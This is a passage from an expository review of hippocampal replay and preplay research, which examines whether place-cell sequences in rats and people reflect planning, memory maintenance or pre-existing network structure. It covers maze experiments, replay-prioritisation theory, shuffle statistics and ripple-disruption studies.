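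The researchers recorded from four rats, with up to 250 place cells active at once, and found 2,028 replays that passed their shuffle tests. Replays that began elsewhere in the arena ended at the home well more often than at any other well. The rats had spent longer at some of the other wells, so time spent at a well can't explain this preference. When the home well moved, these replays ended most often at its new location.

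To compare a replay with the rat's movements, Pfeiffer and Foster drew circles of increasing size around the rat. On each circle they measured the angle between the point where the replayed path crossed it and the point where the rat's real path did. Replays away from home matched the path the rat was about to run much better than the one it had just run. The match held in the first 19 rounds too, when the combination of start and goal was new. These replays also matched the upcoming path better than they matched the direction the rat was facing, so they were not simply of whatever lay in front of it.

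The most informative trips are those on which the rat didn't go straight home. On these trips, the replays matched the path to wherever the rat went, and the home well was represented less than usual. A fixed preference for a favourite place would not explain this difference, because it would be the same on every trip.

Still, a rat could replay a route because it has already decided where to go. Even when the combination of start and goal was new, the rats could have used a stored answer, since they had searched the whole floor and could have learned which way home lay from each part of it. Pfeiffer and Foster acknowledge that a hippocampal code that changes with the current goal might explain some of their results. They also suggest that a replay could strengthen associations along a path, and that the rat would then use those associations as it ran.

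They did not examine replay before a mistake, but *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* reports an experiment that did. In that experiment too, awake replays tended to represent the animal's upcoming journey to a remembered goal, and the replayed path was related to what the animal did next.

### Both arms replayed, one chosen

Shin and colleagues used a W-shaped track with the same alternation rule as Kay and colleagues. Six rats learned the task in a single day, over eight sessions, while the researchers followed the same 216 hippocampal and 154 prefrontal cells throughout.

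At the ends of the outer arms, forward replay came to favour the path the rat took next, but only once the rats were performing well. Over the whole day, 169 forward replays represented that path and 103 represented the equivalent path from the other arm. Early on, reverse replay favoured the path just completed, but this preference faded with practice. The rats seem to have moved from reviewing the past to anticipating the future, though forward replay in an outer arm could reflect a well-learned habit just as easily as a plan, because the only correct move from there is back to the centre.

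At the centre, where the rat has a real choice, 111 forward replays represented the arm that the rat then chose and 91 represented the other one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.55). The researchers could not predict the rat's choice from its replays at any stage of learning. The forward replays mostly represented the paths leading out of the centre, which were the rat's available options, but this tendency disappeared before wrong choices.

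The prefrontal cortex gave a clearer signal. Shin and colleagues paired cells in the hippocampus with cells in the prefrontal cortex and measured how closely each pair's firing was related while the rat ran along a particular path. They then repeated this measurement during replay. If the pattern across all the pairs was similar, the two regions were reactivating that path together. When the hippocampus replayed the path that the rat went on to take, this joint reactivation matched the chosen path better than the alternative. When it replayed the other path, there was no such difference. For future paths, the effect appeared only in the later sessions. Rats with stronger joint reactivation also scored higher on the memory part of the task.

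Shin and colleagues propose that the hippocampus searches through the possibilities and the prefrontal cortex picks one. In the abstract of their published paper, they claim only that joint replay distinguished the correct paths from the alternatives, which suggests a role in planning. Caution is sensible because joint reactivation was also stronger for the path the rat had just completed, which the next choice can't influence. The rat has to remember where it has been to turn correctly. The prefrontal cortex might already hold this memory and a decision based on it, which could produce both effects even if replay contributed nothing to the decision.

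### Goals that keep moving

In all these tasks, where the rat will go next is hard to separate from its past experience. A rat in the arena often goes next to the home well, where it has also received the most rewards that day. On the W-track, both outer arms regularly provide rewards, and the correct next arm is always the one the rat visited less recently. If the brain replayed places that had often been rewarding, or places at risk of being forgotten, an experimenter could easily mistake the replay for a preview of the next trip.

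One team separated these possibilities with an eight-arm maze in which only one arm at a time gave a large reward. The rat started each trial at a home port, then had to hold its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds before choosing an arm, which left plenty of time for replay. Once it found the rewarded arm, it could collect 4 to 15 rewards there over repeated visits. The goal then moved without warning to an arm that had not yet been the goal that session, and the rat had to search again. The arm it had just visited, the arm it would visit next and the previously rewarded arm could therefore all be different.

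The experimenters decoded replays that occurred before the choice in four fully trained rats. With eight arms, each arm would account for 12.5% of the replays that represented an arm by chance. During searches, the previous goal accounted for about 20%, although the rats had stopped going there. The arm they had just visited was replayed far less often than chance. The arm they were about to visit was replayed slightly more often than chance in two rats and not reliably more often in the other two.

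Comparing individual trials didn't reveal a link between replay and choice either. Two of the rats replayed the arm they were about to visit equally often before correct and wrong choices, and the other two replayed it more before wrong ones. If replay reminded the rats of the goal, they should have made more errors when it was missing. A statistical model given the number of replays of each kind could barely distinguish correct trials from errors. Replaying the previous goal didn't change how likely the rat was to go there, so these replays weren't serving as a warning.

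The replays also changed much more slowly than the behaviour. Rats abandoned an old goal within a few trials but kept replaying it throughout the next two goal periods. Replay of a current goal became clearly more common only after the rat had received five or more rewards there. Arms that had never been the goal that day appeared more often in replay if the rat had not visited them for a while. The researchers concluded that replay maintains memories of rewarding and neglected places, and that any planning probably happens at other times, perhaps during theta sweeps.

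This explains much of the earlier evidence. Replays in the arena could have favoured the home well because the rats had received so many rewards there. It explains less well why those replays followed the rat's path when it was about to go somewhere else, since one change of destination doesn't alter the history of rewards. The two experiments also measured different things. Pfeiffer and Foster compared the exact shape of each path, while the eight-arm experiment recorded only which arm a replay represented and did not separate forward from reverse replays. The rats in the eight-arm experiment had weeks of training, so they may no longer have needed replay to choose well. That experiment is still the better test of whether replay guides choice, because the rats' past rewards, recent visits and next trip could involve different arms.

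Other recordings show little replay at the point where planning would be most useful. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats had to avoid an arm where they would receive a shock. Almost all their replays occurred at the main reward site, where the experimenters confined them for ten seconds between trials. Only a handful occurred just before the entrance to the arms. One rat had two replays there, both of running up a shock arm, and then chose the safe arm. Another sometimes replayed the shock arm and then the safe one, as if comparing them, but only one arm was open on those trials. With so few events, either pattern could be a coincidence.

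### Hungry rats and thirsty rats

Researchers can run the reward-change test from the first section by changing what an animal wants. In one such experiment, four rats chose freely between food in the left arm of a T-maze and water in the right. The researchers restricted the rats' food one day and their water the next.

On days when the rats were hungry, they went more often to the food arm, but their replays shifted towards the water arm. On days when they were thirsty, the pattern was the opposite. The shift in replay was already present while the rats rested before the day's first run, when 13 of the 15 day-to-day changes in replay went in the opposite direction to the rats' choices. Running mostly to one side during the day did not reverse the effect.

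Neither simple account of replay predicts this. If replay previewed the preferred option, thirsty rats should have replayed the way to water. If it recorded recent experience, their replays should have shifted towards the water arm by the end of a thirsty day, after many trips to the water. A delayed record could explain why, before the task, rats usually replayed the arm they had favoured the day before. But rats with a stronger preference one day did not show a stronger bias the next morning. Instead, the morning's bias was stronger when the rats went on to favour the other arm more strongly that day, which points to hunger and thirst themselves as the cause.

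The need to maintain neglected memories doesn't easily explain the result either. It would explain replays late in a session, when the rats had been ignoring one arm for an hour, but not the bias before the task, when they replayed the arm they had visited most in the previous session. Preparing for the next day, when the rats' needs would be reversed, could explain the bias after the task but not the one before it.

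The experiment did not test whether a replay just before a particular run influenced that run. The shift was clearest when the researchers combined all replays, and forward replays alone showed the same pattern too weakly to rule out chance (p = 0.10). The result therefore counts against the idea that replay simply previews the preferred outcome, but it does not settle whether the rats compared their options in some other way.

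### Replay as preparation for later choices

Defenders of a role for replay in decisions can reply that replay might change the stored values the rat will use later, as in Dyna. If so, there's no reason to expect each replay to match the next trip. A replay of the left arm today could improve a choice at the same junction tomorrow.

A theory of this kind has to say which of the many possible replays the brain should carry out. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, build on an influential answer from 2018, which treats each replay of a step as one update to a stored value and ranks the possible updates by how much extra reward they should bring:

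value of a replay = gain × need

Gain is how much better the agent would choose in the replayed place as a result of the update. If the agent replays an action in state s, and its policy changes from π_old to π_new, then

gain = Σ π_new(a | s) Q_new(s, a) − Σ π_old(a | s) Q_new(s, a)

where both sums run over the actions available in s. Both use the new values, so the gain comes only from choosing differently. An update that raises the value of an action the agent already prefers brings little or no gain, however large the change.

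Need is how often the agent can expect to be in that place in future, with later visits counting for less:

need = Σ γⁱ P(in s after i steps)

The sum runs over the present step (i = 0) and all future steps. It equals the successor representation's entry for s, starting from the agent's current state.

The small maze from the first section shows how the two terms work together. Going left through room L is worth 4 pellets. Going right through room R is worth 2, because the rat usually goes on from there to box B. The rat is at the start and has just learned that box C, which also opens off R, now holds 10 pellets. Suppose it takes its preferred action nine times out of ten and the other one otherwise. Suppose also that each replay replaces the old value completely and that there is no discounting.

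| Step replayed | Gain | Need | Gain × need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to L | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Start to R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R to C | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

The rat will probably go left next, but replaying that step gains nothing because its stored value of 4 is already correct. Replaying the step from R to C raises its value from 0 to 10. Before the update, the rat would have taken the exit to B nine times out of ten and averaged 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 pellets. Afterwards it would favour C and average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, a gain of 6.4. The need is only 0.1 because the rat rarely goes right, but this is still the most valuable replay. It represents a place the rat does not currently intend to visit.

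The update also changes what is worth replaying next. Room R is now worth 10, so replaying the step from the start to R raises the value of going right from 2 to 10 and makes right the preferred direction. That replay has a gain of 4.8 and a need of 1. With both steps replayed, the rat has gone through the route to C backwards and will probably turn right. If something had interrupted it after the first replay, it would probably have turned left, and an experimenter would have found no connection between what it replayed and what it did.

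The theory accounts for both directions of replay. An unexpected reward makes gain high just behind the animal, which favours reverse replay. Need is usually highest just ahead of the animal, which favours forward replay before a run. Forward replays should therefore resemble the next path quite often, even when they don't affect where the animal goes. The theory also makes planning harder to distinguish from caching, because a replay that changes a value just before a choice counts as planning, but the same replay an hour earlier would leave a cached answer.

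*Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that replay favours surprising outcomes. The researchers trained rats on a maze that separated rewards from prediction errors. A learning model in which replay favoured experiences with large prediction errors fitted the rats' choices over many days better than models with no replay, random replay or replay that favoured rewards. Recordings from the hippocampus and the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, also showed that replay after learning favoured reward-prediction signals.

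The eight-arm maze is harder for the theory to explain. Replaying an old goal should be useful just after it stops giving reward, while the rat still overvalues it. Once the rat has given up on the arm, further replays can't improve its choices, so the gain should be close to zero. Yet the rats kept replaying old goals through two more changes of goal. The theory also doesn't explain how a brain could find the best replay with little computation, since calculating the gain exactly requires knowing what a replay would change before carrying it out.

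Antonov and Dayan address another limitation of the original theory, which assumes that an animal already knows its environment. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two options. One is known to give a reward 51% of the time, and the agent estimates from little evidence that the other does so 50% of the time. An agent that ignores its uncertainty gains more by replaying the 51% option, but one that takes it into account gains more by replaying the uncertain option. If it tries that option and does well, it can keep choosing it, and if it does badly, it can return to the 51% option having lost very little.

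To work this out, the agent has to simulate changes in its beliefs as well as in its position. Each imagined trial of the uncertain option leads to two possible belief states, one after a reward and one after a failure, and each of those branches again. The number of branches grows so fast that Antonov and Dayan cut the tree off after a few steps. They then apply gain and need to the belief states that remain. Their theory describes what an animal should replay to explore well, and so far its support comes mainly from simulations.

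Exploratory replay might help explain why rats replay places they have not visited lately, if they become less certain of a place as time passes. It doesn't obviously explain why they replay old goals. In the eight-arm maze, an arm that had stopped giving reward hardly ever became the goal again in the same session, so there was little to discover by going back, though the rats may not have known that.

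### Replay in people

Researchers usually can't record from individual place cells in humans, so they show people sequences of pictures and use magnetoencephalography (MEG) to detect when the pattern of brain activity for one picture quickly follows the pattern for another. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* to look for both replay that supports planning and replay that preserves memories in the same task.

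The volunteers moved between two "worlds". In each, they chose between two paths of three pictures, and each path earned points that drifted over time. Each world had two starting screens, which led to the same pair of paths. When volunteers returned to a world and saw the same starting screen as before, they could just repeat or avoid their last action, but when they saw the other screen, they had to work out which option now led to the path they wanted.

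Before a choice, replay of the current world's paths was stronger when the starting screen had changed, which is when planning was more useful. Each picture's pattern followed the previous one by about 70 milliseconds. After the volunteers had seen their points and had nothing left to decide, replay was instead stronger for paths they had visited less in the recent past. Replay may therefore serve both planning and maintaining memories, at different moments. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also found support for both in their review of the animal evidence.

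The planning result shows that replay increased when looking ahead was useful, but not that replay helped people choose. Wimmer and colleagues combined both paths in the current world to get a strong enough signal, so their measure can't show whether replay favoured the path the person then took. People also chose more slowly after the starting screen changed, and replay might increase with any kind of effort.

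People also seem to replay new plans while they rest. In an experiment reported in *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, volunteers learned that the rewards had changed and then had a break before making any more choices. Afterwards, their favourite moves overlapped with their earlier ones by only 14%, compared with 53% across the other breaks. During the break, their brains replayed the moves they would later choose (p = 0.02), as the Dyna arrangement would predict.

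It's also possible that the volunteers replayed their new moves because they had already chosen them. The same problem affects the recordings from rats. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* notes that an animal's intentions and history influence what it replays. This makes it hard to show that the replay affects what the animal does.

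## Preplay: sequences that appear before the experience they match

Most replays trace routes that the animal has already run, at least in part. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2010), in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*, reported firing sequences that matched a track before the animal had set foot on it, and called this preplay. Some of the animals had not even seen the track, so they had no basis for planning a route along it, even though preplay sounds like a clear case of a brain representing the future. Researchers still disagree about whether the match is real. If it is, it needs an explanation other than planning.

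### Recordings made before the first run

In the first experiment, each mouse ran back and forth on a familiar straight track and rested at its ends, while a barrier closed off a new arm. The researchers then removed the barrier and let the mouse explore, which showed them the order of the place fields along the new arm. They searched the earlier rests for bursts in which the same cells had fired in that order, forward or in reverse.

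Among bursts that included at least four of the new arm's cells, 14.2% matched the new arm, compared with 3.2% expected by chance. Few of these could have been replays of the familiar track. Of the 75 matching bursts, 54 had no significant correlation with the familiar track, and another 12 matched the new arm better.

The mice might still have treated the new arm as an extension of the old one. To rule this out, Dragoi and Tonegawa recorded from four mice that had never been on a straight track, while they rested in a box whose high walls kept them from seeing one. Of the bursts recorded in the box, 16.1% matched the firing sequence from the mice's later first run on a track.

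In *Distinct preplay of multiple novel spatial experiences in the rat*, Dragoi and Tonegawa (2013) repeated the test with three rats and brought the track into the room only after the first hour of rest. This time 9.8% of the bursts matched. When they used a position decoder instead of comparing firing orders, the decoded path fitted the track better than 97.5% of shuffled versions did in 7.3% of bursts, and better than 99% did in 4% of bursts. By chance, at most 2.5% and 1% of bursts would meet these cut-offs.

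The rats later explored two more tracks, which joined the first in a U shape. About 7% of the bursts from that first rest matched each track, and only 1.5% matched more than one. Dragoi and Tonegawa estimated that the cells they recorded could preplay at least 15 different tracks. That is roughly 100% divided by 7%, and it assumes that every remaining burst would match some track. The estimate also counts against reading preplay as a forecast, because if an hour of rest contains matches for 15 possible tracks, nothing in it would show which one the rat will run next.

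### How the test works, and how the shuffle changes the answer

All these percentages come from the same kind of test. Suppose six cells, A to F, have their fields in alphabetical order along a track, and in one burst they fire in the order A, C, B, D, E, F. The researcher first gives the burst a score, the rank-order correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of cells, and d is the difference between a cell's position in the burst and its position on the track. B and C are each off by one place, so Σd² is 2 and r is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. r is 1 for a perfect forward match and −1 for a perfect reverse match.

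The researcher then shuffles the cells' labels and recalculates the score hundreds of times to see how high it gets by chance. With six cells there are only 720 possible orders, so we can check them all. Ignoring the sign, 24 of them (3.3%) score 0.88 or more. Including the next-highest score would raise that share to 5.8%, so the cut-off at the usual 5% level is 0.88, and this burst passes. The researcher tests every burst this way and checks whether more than 3.3% pass, the share expected by chance.

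The test is crude when few cells fire. Four cells can fire in 24 orders, two of which match perfectly, one in each direction. With three cells, two of the six possible orders match. Dragoi and Tonegawa looked at triplets of cells that had been silent while the mice ran the familiar track, and 16 of 24 fired in a perfect order, compared with 8 expected by chance.

Now suppose that the six cells belong to two tightly connected groups, ABC and DEF. The cells in each group fire together and have their fields in the same half of the track, but their order within the group is random. There are 72 possible orders, because either group can go first and each can fire in six ways. Of these, 18 score 0.88 or more, so a quarter of all bursts pass the test.

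A different shuffle would keep each group together but reorder the cells within each group and sometimes swap the two groups. The cut-off would then be based on those 72 orders, and only the two perfect orders would be rare enough to pass.

| Shuffle | Possible orders | Cut-off | Passes expected by luck | Bursts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cell can take any place | 720 | 0.88 | 3.3% | 25% |
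| Cells stay with their group | 72 | 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The bursts and the scores are the same in both rows. The free shuffle correctly detects that the firing is related to the layout of the track. The grouped shuffle shows that there is no order beyond the division into two halves. Someone using only the free shuffle could easily report that a quarter of the bursts traced a path along the track, when none did except by chance.

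Repetition can also inflate the number of matches. If a resting brain produces the same order a hundred times, and that order happens to resemble the order on the track, the test counts one coincidence as a hundred successes. Dragoi and Tonegawa calculated some of their P values, which were as small as 10⁻²⁰⁰, by treating every burst as an independent trial. In the rats, they also compared the whole set of scores with each of 500 shuffled sets. This comparison would account for the repetition if each set applied one shuffled order to all the bursts.

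Other researchers shift each cell's place field along the track, shift its spikes in time, or shift the decoded positions. *Experience-driven rate modulation is reinstated during hippocampal replay* counts an event only if it scores higher than 95% of the shuffled versions of every kind, with 1,000 versions of each. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* compares two shuffles over a range of cut-offs and also checks, ignoring order, whether the cells that fired in an event favour the same track as the sequence does. A reviewer of that paper pointed out that the p-value still depends on the type of shuffle. According to *On the methods for reactivation and replay analysis*, no two studies use exactly the same approach, so 16% from one laboratory and 4% from another may not be measures of the same thing.

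### An arm the rats could see

Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, also reported preplay, in rats that knew something about the place in advance. Four rats ran up and down the stem of a T-shaped track while a transparent barrier kept them out of both arms. The experimenters then put food in one arm while the rats watched, and the rats rested for about an hour before they could enter either arm.

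During that rest, 7.37% of the bursts matched the arm that had held food, against 4.86% in shuffled data. For the other arm the figures were 4.41% and 4.22%, a difference no greater than expected by chance. Neither arm showed preplay across the four rats in a rest period before they had seen the track, so the sight of food in the arm, or the interest it aroused, seems to have produced the sequences. The effect remained after correcting for the fact that cells for the food arm fired more than cells for the other arm during the cueing.

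These sequences are more plausible as representations of the future than the ones from the closed box, because the rats had seen the arm and wanted to get into it. When the barrier came down, all four rats turned towards it first. But the effect is small, about 40 more bursts out of 1,628 than expected by chance, and looking at an arm is itself an experience that a brain could replay. A rat that remembered where it had seen food would also turn that way, so the experiment can't show that the sequences guided the choice.

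Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also looked for preplay of the kind found in the closed box. They compared bursts from the first rest with the stem, which the rats had not yet seen or run on. Of these bursts, 4.12% matched, against 4.08% expected by chance. A second measure, based on the whole distribution of scores, came close to significance (p = 0.053).

### A search with hundreds of cells

Silva, Feng and Foster (2015) challenged preplay most directly, in *Trajectory events across hippocampal place-cells require previous experience*. They recorded from hundreds of place cells while rats explored several new tracks. Sleep before the first run contained many bursts, but the order in which cells fired in them was unrelated to the order of their fields on the tracks. After the runs, the bursts did trace paths. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of synaptic learning require, prevented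 these path-like bursts from developing when given during the runs.

Neither the choice of score nor the number of cells explains the disagreement. Silva and colleagues began with the same correlation measure as the earlier reports, and when they repeated the analysis with only 15 cells at a time, the median absolute correlation was 0.35 in the real data and 0.36 in the shuffled data.

Dragoi and Tonegawa had attributed earlier failures to find preplay to small samples or insensitive methods, such as comparing cells only in pairs. Neither explanation fits the study by Silva and colleagues very well. Defenders of preplay also argue that the hippocampus is never a blank slate, and that sleep after a run mostly repeats the network's default patterns, with a smaller contribution from the run itself. That may be true, but then Silva and colleagues should have found matches before the run, and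 they didn't.

The dispute remains open. The grouped cells in the example suggest how a coarse match might be statistically significant in one set of recordings but not in another, depending on which cells the electrodes pick up and how the researchers count. If preplay does occur, the effect is modest, since decoded paths in the rats exceeded chance by only three to five percentage points.

### Sequences from random connections

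A firing sequence could match a later experience without predicting it. *Ripples Make Waves*, a review from the year after the first report, judged preplay far more plausible as a way of preparing groups of cells to store something new than as a plan. Dragoi (2013) similarly argues in *Internal operations in the hippocampus* that the hippocampus already has a repertoire of firing sequences, and that a new experience selects some of them instead of creating an order from nothing.

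In support, he cites an experiment in which he and his colleagues artificially strengthened connections inside the hippocampus. New sequences of place fields appeared even though the rats' surroundings stayed the same. So internal connections help determine where cells fire. They also help determine the order in which cells fire at rest, when no track is driving them.

It is hard to say what the existing connections contain. In many models of replay, they form a map in which cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. Azizi, Wiskott and Cheng (2013), in *A computational model for preplay in the hippocampus*, note that a network with a single stored map could generate preplay, but that remapping implies the hippocampus holds many maps. Rats tested in as many as 11 environments showed no sign of reusing an old map.

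*Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* (Breffle, Germaine and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated network with no stored maps. Each excitatory cell is randomly assigned to one or more clusters, and cells can excite each other only if they share a cluster. A typical version has 15 clusters and the average cell belongs to 1.25 of them, so most cells belong to one cluster and a few link two or more. The connections never change, so the network can't learn.

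To simulate a run, Breffle and colleagues give the cells inputs that rise or fall steadily along the track, as the apparent size of a landmark would for a moving animal. The strength of each input is random but depends partly on the cell's clusters. The cells develop place fields all along the track, and cells that share clusters tend to have similar fields. To simulate sleep, the researchers turn off the location inputs. Bursts of activity then start spontaneously and spread through the clusters. When they decode these bursts using the place fields from the run, many look like paths along the track. The match is best when the clusters are mostly separate but overlap enough for activity to pass between them.

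Here the sleep sequence and the place fields resemble each other because the same random connections shaped both. The network has no information about the track while it sleeps, and place fields on a different track would match other sleep sequences. The apparent foresight comes from the decoder, which researchers can build only after the run, once they know where each cell fires. Under this report's definition, this kind of preplay isn't a prospective representation, because the activity doesn't stand for the track when it occurs. A ready-made sequence might still help an animal learn a new place faster, as Dragoi and Tonegawa suggest.

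The model is also relevant to replay, because rats can replay a track after a single lap. This leaves little time to build new connections, which Breffle and colleagues take as a sign that the necessary connections already exist. Pfeiffer likewise lists, as one possible explanation of replay, that it incidentally reflects existing groups of cells.

### Baselines without the learning

A shuffle shows how often a match would occur if the cells' firing order had nothing to do with their place fields. It can't show how much of the match comes from learning, because it destroys the order that existed before learning along with everything else. For that, researchers need recordings from before the experience. In the mice, 16.2% of bursts matched the familiar track they had been running, and in the separate test 16.1% matched a track they had yet to run. Both figures look impressive beside a shuffle,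 but side by side they give no sign that experience added anything. (The bursts came from different sessions and different kinds of rest, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Grosmark and Buzsaki (2016) made a fairer comparison by applying the same decoder to ripples from sleep before and after rats explored a new track. *Experience-driven rate modulation is reinstated during hippocampal replay* also compares activity before and after experience. Many cells fire faster on one track than on another. After the rats had run both tracks, this difference predicted how fast the cells fired during replays of each track in 8 of 10 sessions, compared with only one in the sleep beforehand.

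Probes of artificial networks have the same two controls. The counterpart of the shuffle is a control task. Suppose a probe predicts each word's grammatical role from a language model's activations. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's success is weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

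For a trained network, the equivalent of the sleep before the run is an untrained network with the same layers but random weights. Suppose a probe predicts a future move correctly 60% of the time in the trained network and 35% in the untrained one, when guessing would give 10%. The trained score is 50 points above guessing, but only 25 of those points depend on what the network learned. The probe can beat guessing even in an untrained network because random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so the probe can still use information about the board. Work on chess-playing networks uses this baseline for that reason.

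A rat has already spent its life moving around cages and being handled before its first run, so it isn't equivalent to an untrained network, whose random weights reflect no learning. Recording before the run excludes only the effect of that track, and Dragoi and Tonegawa suggest that preplay probably reflects many earlier experiences. The clustered model is closer to an untrained network, and its bursts can still be decoded as paths.

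## Experiments that alter the hippocampus's forward sequences

To find out whether a rat uses its hippocampal sequences to choose, researchers have to change the sequences and see whether the choices change too. Destroying part of the hippocampus is the crudest method, because it removes place cells, sweeps and replay together. Interrupting ripples is more selective, and a few experiments have targeted the activity that represents a particular place. More selective changes make it easier to link a rat's behaviour to what its cells represented.

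### Damage and disconnection

In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) tested whether rats still pause and choose well after losing much of the hippocampus. They hid food in one of four boxes at the ends of a branching maze. A rat searched until it found the food, made nine more runs with the food in the same place, and then had to search again. A toxin had destroyed about 60% of the cell layers in the hippocampus of six rats, and five others had undergone a sham operation.

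The rats with lesions chose less accurately than the sham rats, both while searching and after they had found the food, but looked back and forth (VTE) about as often overall. The sham rats showed more VTE before they found the food than afterwards, while the rats with lesions showed no clear difference. In a second task, the food was behind either a black or a white curtain, and the lesions affected neither accuracy nor VTE. When the experimenters added a grey curtain, both groups showed more VTE and made more mistakes.

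So a rat can show VTE with much of its hippocampus missing, and head movements alone are poor evidence that it is mentally running through remembered paths. The hippocampus does seem to affect when VTE occurs in tasks that depend on memory for places. But the rats' poor choices don't show that they needed theta sweeps, since a rat that forgets which boxes it has tried will choose badly however it makes decisions.

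In *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony*, Stout, Hallock and colleagues (2022) temporarily silenced the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the hippocampus with the prefrontal cortex, and left the hippocampus itself intact. Their nine rats had learned to alternate between the arms of a T-maze, with a 30-second wait between runs. VTE was as frequent as before, although the researchers had expected less of it because earlier experiments that disrupted either the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex had reduced it. But the rats chose worse on the runs that included VTE (p = 0.04). Some kept going back to an arm where they had just found no reward, and VTE became more common on these repeated errors. The theta rhythms of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex were also less closely coordinated during VTE.

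These rats seem to have benefited little from VTE, as would be expected if the prefrontal cortex has to evaluate what the hippocampus represents. However, accuracy also differed between conditions on runs without VTE, so the silencing may instead have impaired the rats' memory of the last arm they visited.

### Interrupting and prolonging ripples

A ripple lasts about a tenth of a second, so researchers interrupt it with a computer that monitors the hippocampal signal and triggers a brief stimulation when a ripple begins, disrupting the rest. In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) did this while rats learned to alternate between the two outer arms of a three-arm maze. The rats learned more slowly and performed worse throughout training. Their place fields and the reactivation in ripples after the task stayed intact, so the interruptions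 had not simply damaged the map.

The rats had trouble choosing between the two outer arms, which depends on remembering the last one visited. They had no such trouble returning to the centre, which is always the correct move from an outer arm. We'd expect this if ripples helped the rats consider their options, but also if ripples helped them remember where they had just been.

In *Long-duration hippocampal sharp wave ripples improve memory* (2019), Fernández-Ruiz, Oliva and colleagues used optogenetics, a technique for controlling genetically modified neurons with light, to make ripples last longer, and rats learned an alternation task faster. As a control, they induced extra ripples at random moments, which didn't help, showing that more ripple-like activity is not enough.

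The randomly induced ripples also contained little information about places, whereas in the prolonged ripples, the sequence already under way influenced which cells joined in, and the newly recruited cells represented either arm of the maze. This difference makes it more plausible that a ripple's content matters. But the experimenters did not choose which arm the prolonged ripples represented, so they couldn't test whether representing the left arm makes a rat go left.

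### What else a ripple does

Interrupting a ripple removes more than the path it represents. Ripples coordinate firing across many brain regions and may help keep the hippocampal map stable. In one experiment, researchers inhibited hippocampal cells during awake ripples and found that the cells' place fields had changed when they tested the animals after an hour's rest. Interruption also affects both forward and reverse replays, including replays of places irrelevant to the next choice.

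Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012), in *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp-wave ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, found that ripples can matter in a task that doesn't involve planning a path. They trained rabbits to blink in response to a signal that came shortly before a stimulus to the eye. Between trials, they showed the rabbits a bright light, either just after a ripple or regardless of hippocampal activity. The rabbits learned especially poorly when the light followed ripples, although the light left the ripples intact. The activity that normally follows a ripple therefore seems to matter for learning, and stimulation that cuts a ripple short could easily disturb that activity too.

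Interrupting ripples also misses the replays that occur without a ripple. Widloski and Foster found that ripples tended to accompany replay when the replayed path crossed certain parts of the arena, regardless of where the rat was. Interrupting every ripple could therefore remove more replays of some places than of others.

### Three tasks with no effect

If rats need ripples to preview their next move, interrupting the ripples should impair their choices even in a task they know well. Deceuninck and Kloosterman tested this in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (2024), using three tasks with five rats in each. In the first, a rat visited four arms of an eight-arm maze and then had to visit the other four. In the second, it had to learn which four arms contained food that day. In the third, it had to learn the order in which to visit four arms.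 The rats already knew the rules, but the locations changed every trial or every day.

The researchers compared interrupted ripples with two controls. In one, they delivered no stimulation. In the other, they delayed each pulse by 150 to 250 milliseconds, so the rats received similar stimulation but most of their ripples finished uninterrupted.

| What the table counts | Ripples interrupted | Delayed pulses | No pulses |
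|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining four arms: trials without an error | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Day's four rewarded arms: late trials without an error | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| Day's order of arms: sets of five correct visits in a row | 67% | 71% | 63% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The rats also learned the new locations at similar speeds and didn't stay longer at the centre of the maze, as they might have if they were less sure where to go.

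The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. In the first task, a real drop of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The pulses also came late, because a computer can't detect a ripple until it has started. The typical delay was 37 milliseconds. For the three-quarters of ripples that lasted less than a tenth of a second, more than half the ripple was over by then. A sequence that started at the centre of the maze could already have moved some way into an arm. The experiment also didn't include a task in which the interruptions did harm, which would have shown that they were effective. However, the same laboratory had previously used the same method after learning, and it weakened rats' memory for places with large rewards.

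Ripples may have mattered in the alternation task but not in these three because the rats in the earlier experiments were learning an unfamiliar rule over several days. Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest that awake ripples have a slow effect that accumulates over hours or longer. If so, ripples would mainly improve the stored values or habits that a rat uses later, as in Dyna, and its next choice could come from those already cached. They also consider the possibility that ripples do help rats keep recent places in mind, but only while the task is new. Rats might then use ripples to plan early in training and later manage without them.

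In 2016, Papale and colleagues reported that interrupting ripples made rats show more VTE at a choice point. This fits better with the idea that ripples help a rat settle what to do in advance, so that without them it has more to work out at the choice point, than with the idea that ripples and VTE are two parts of one planning process. In that case, we might expect disrupting one to reduce the other.

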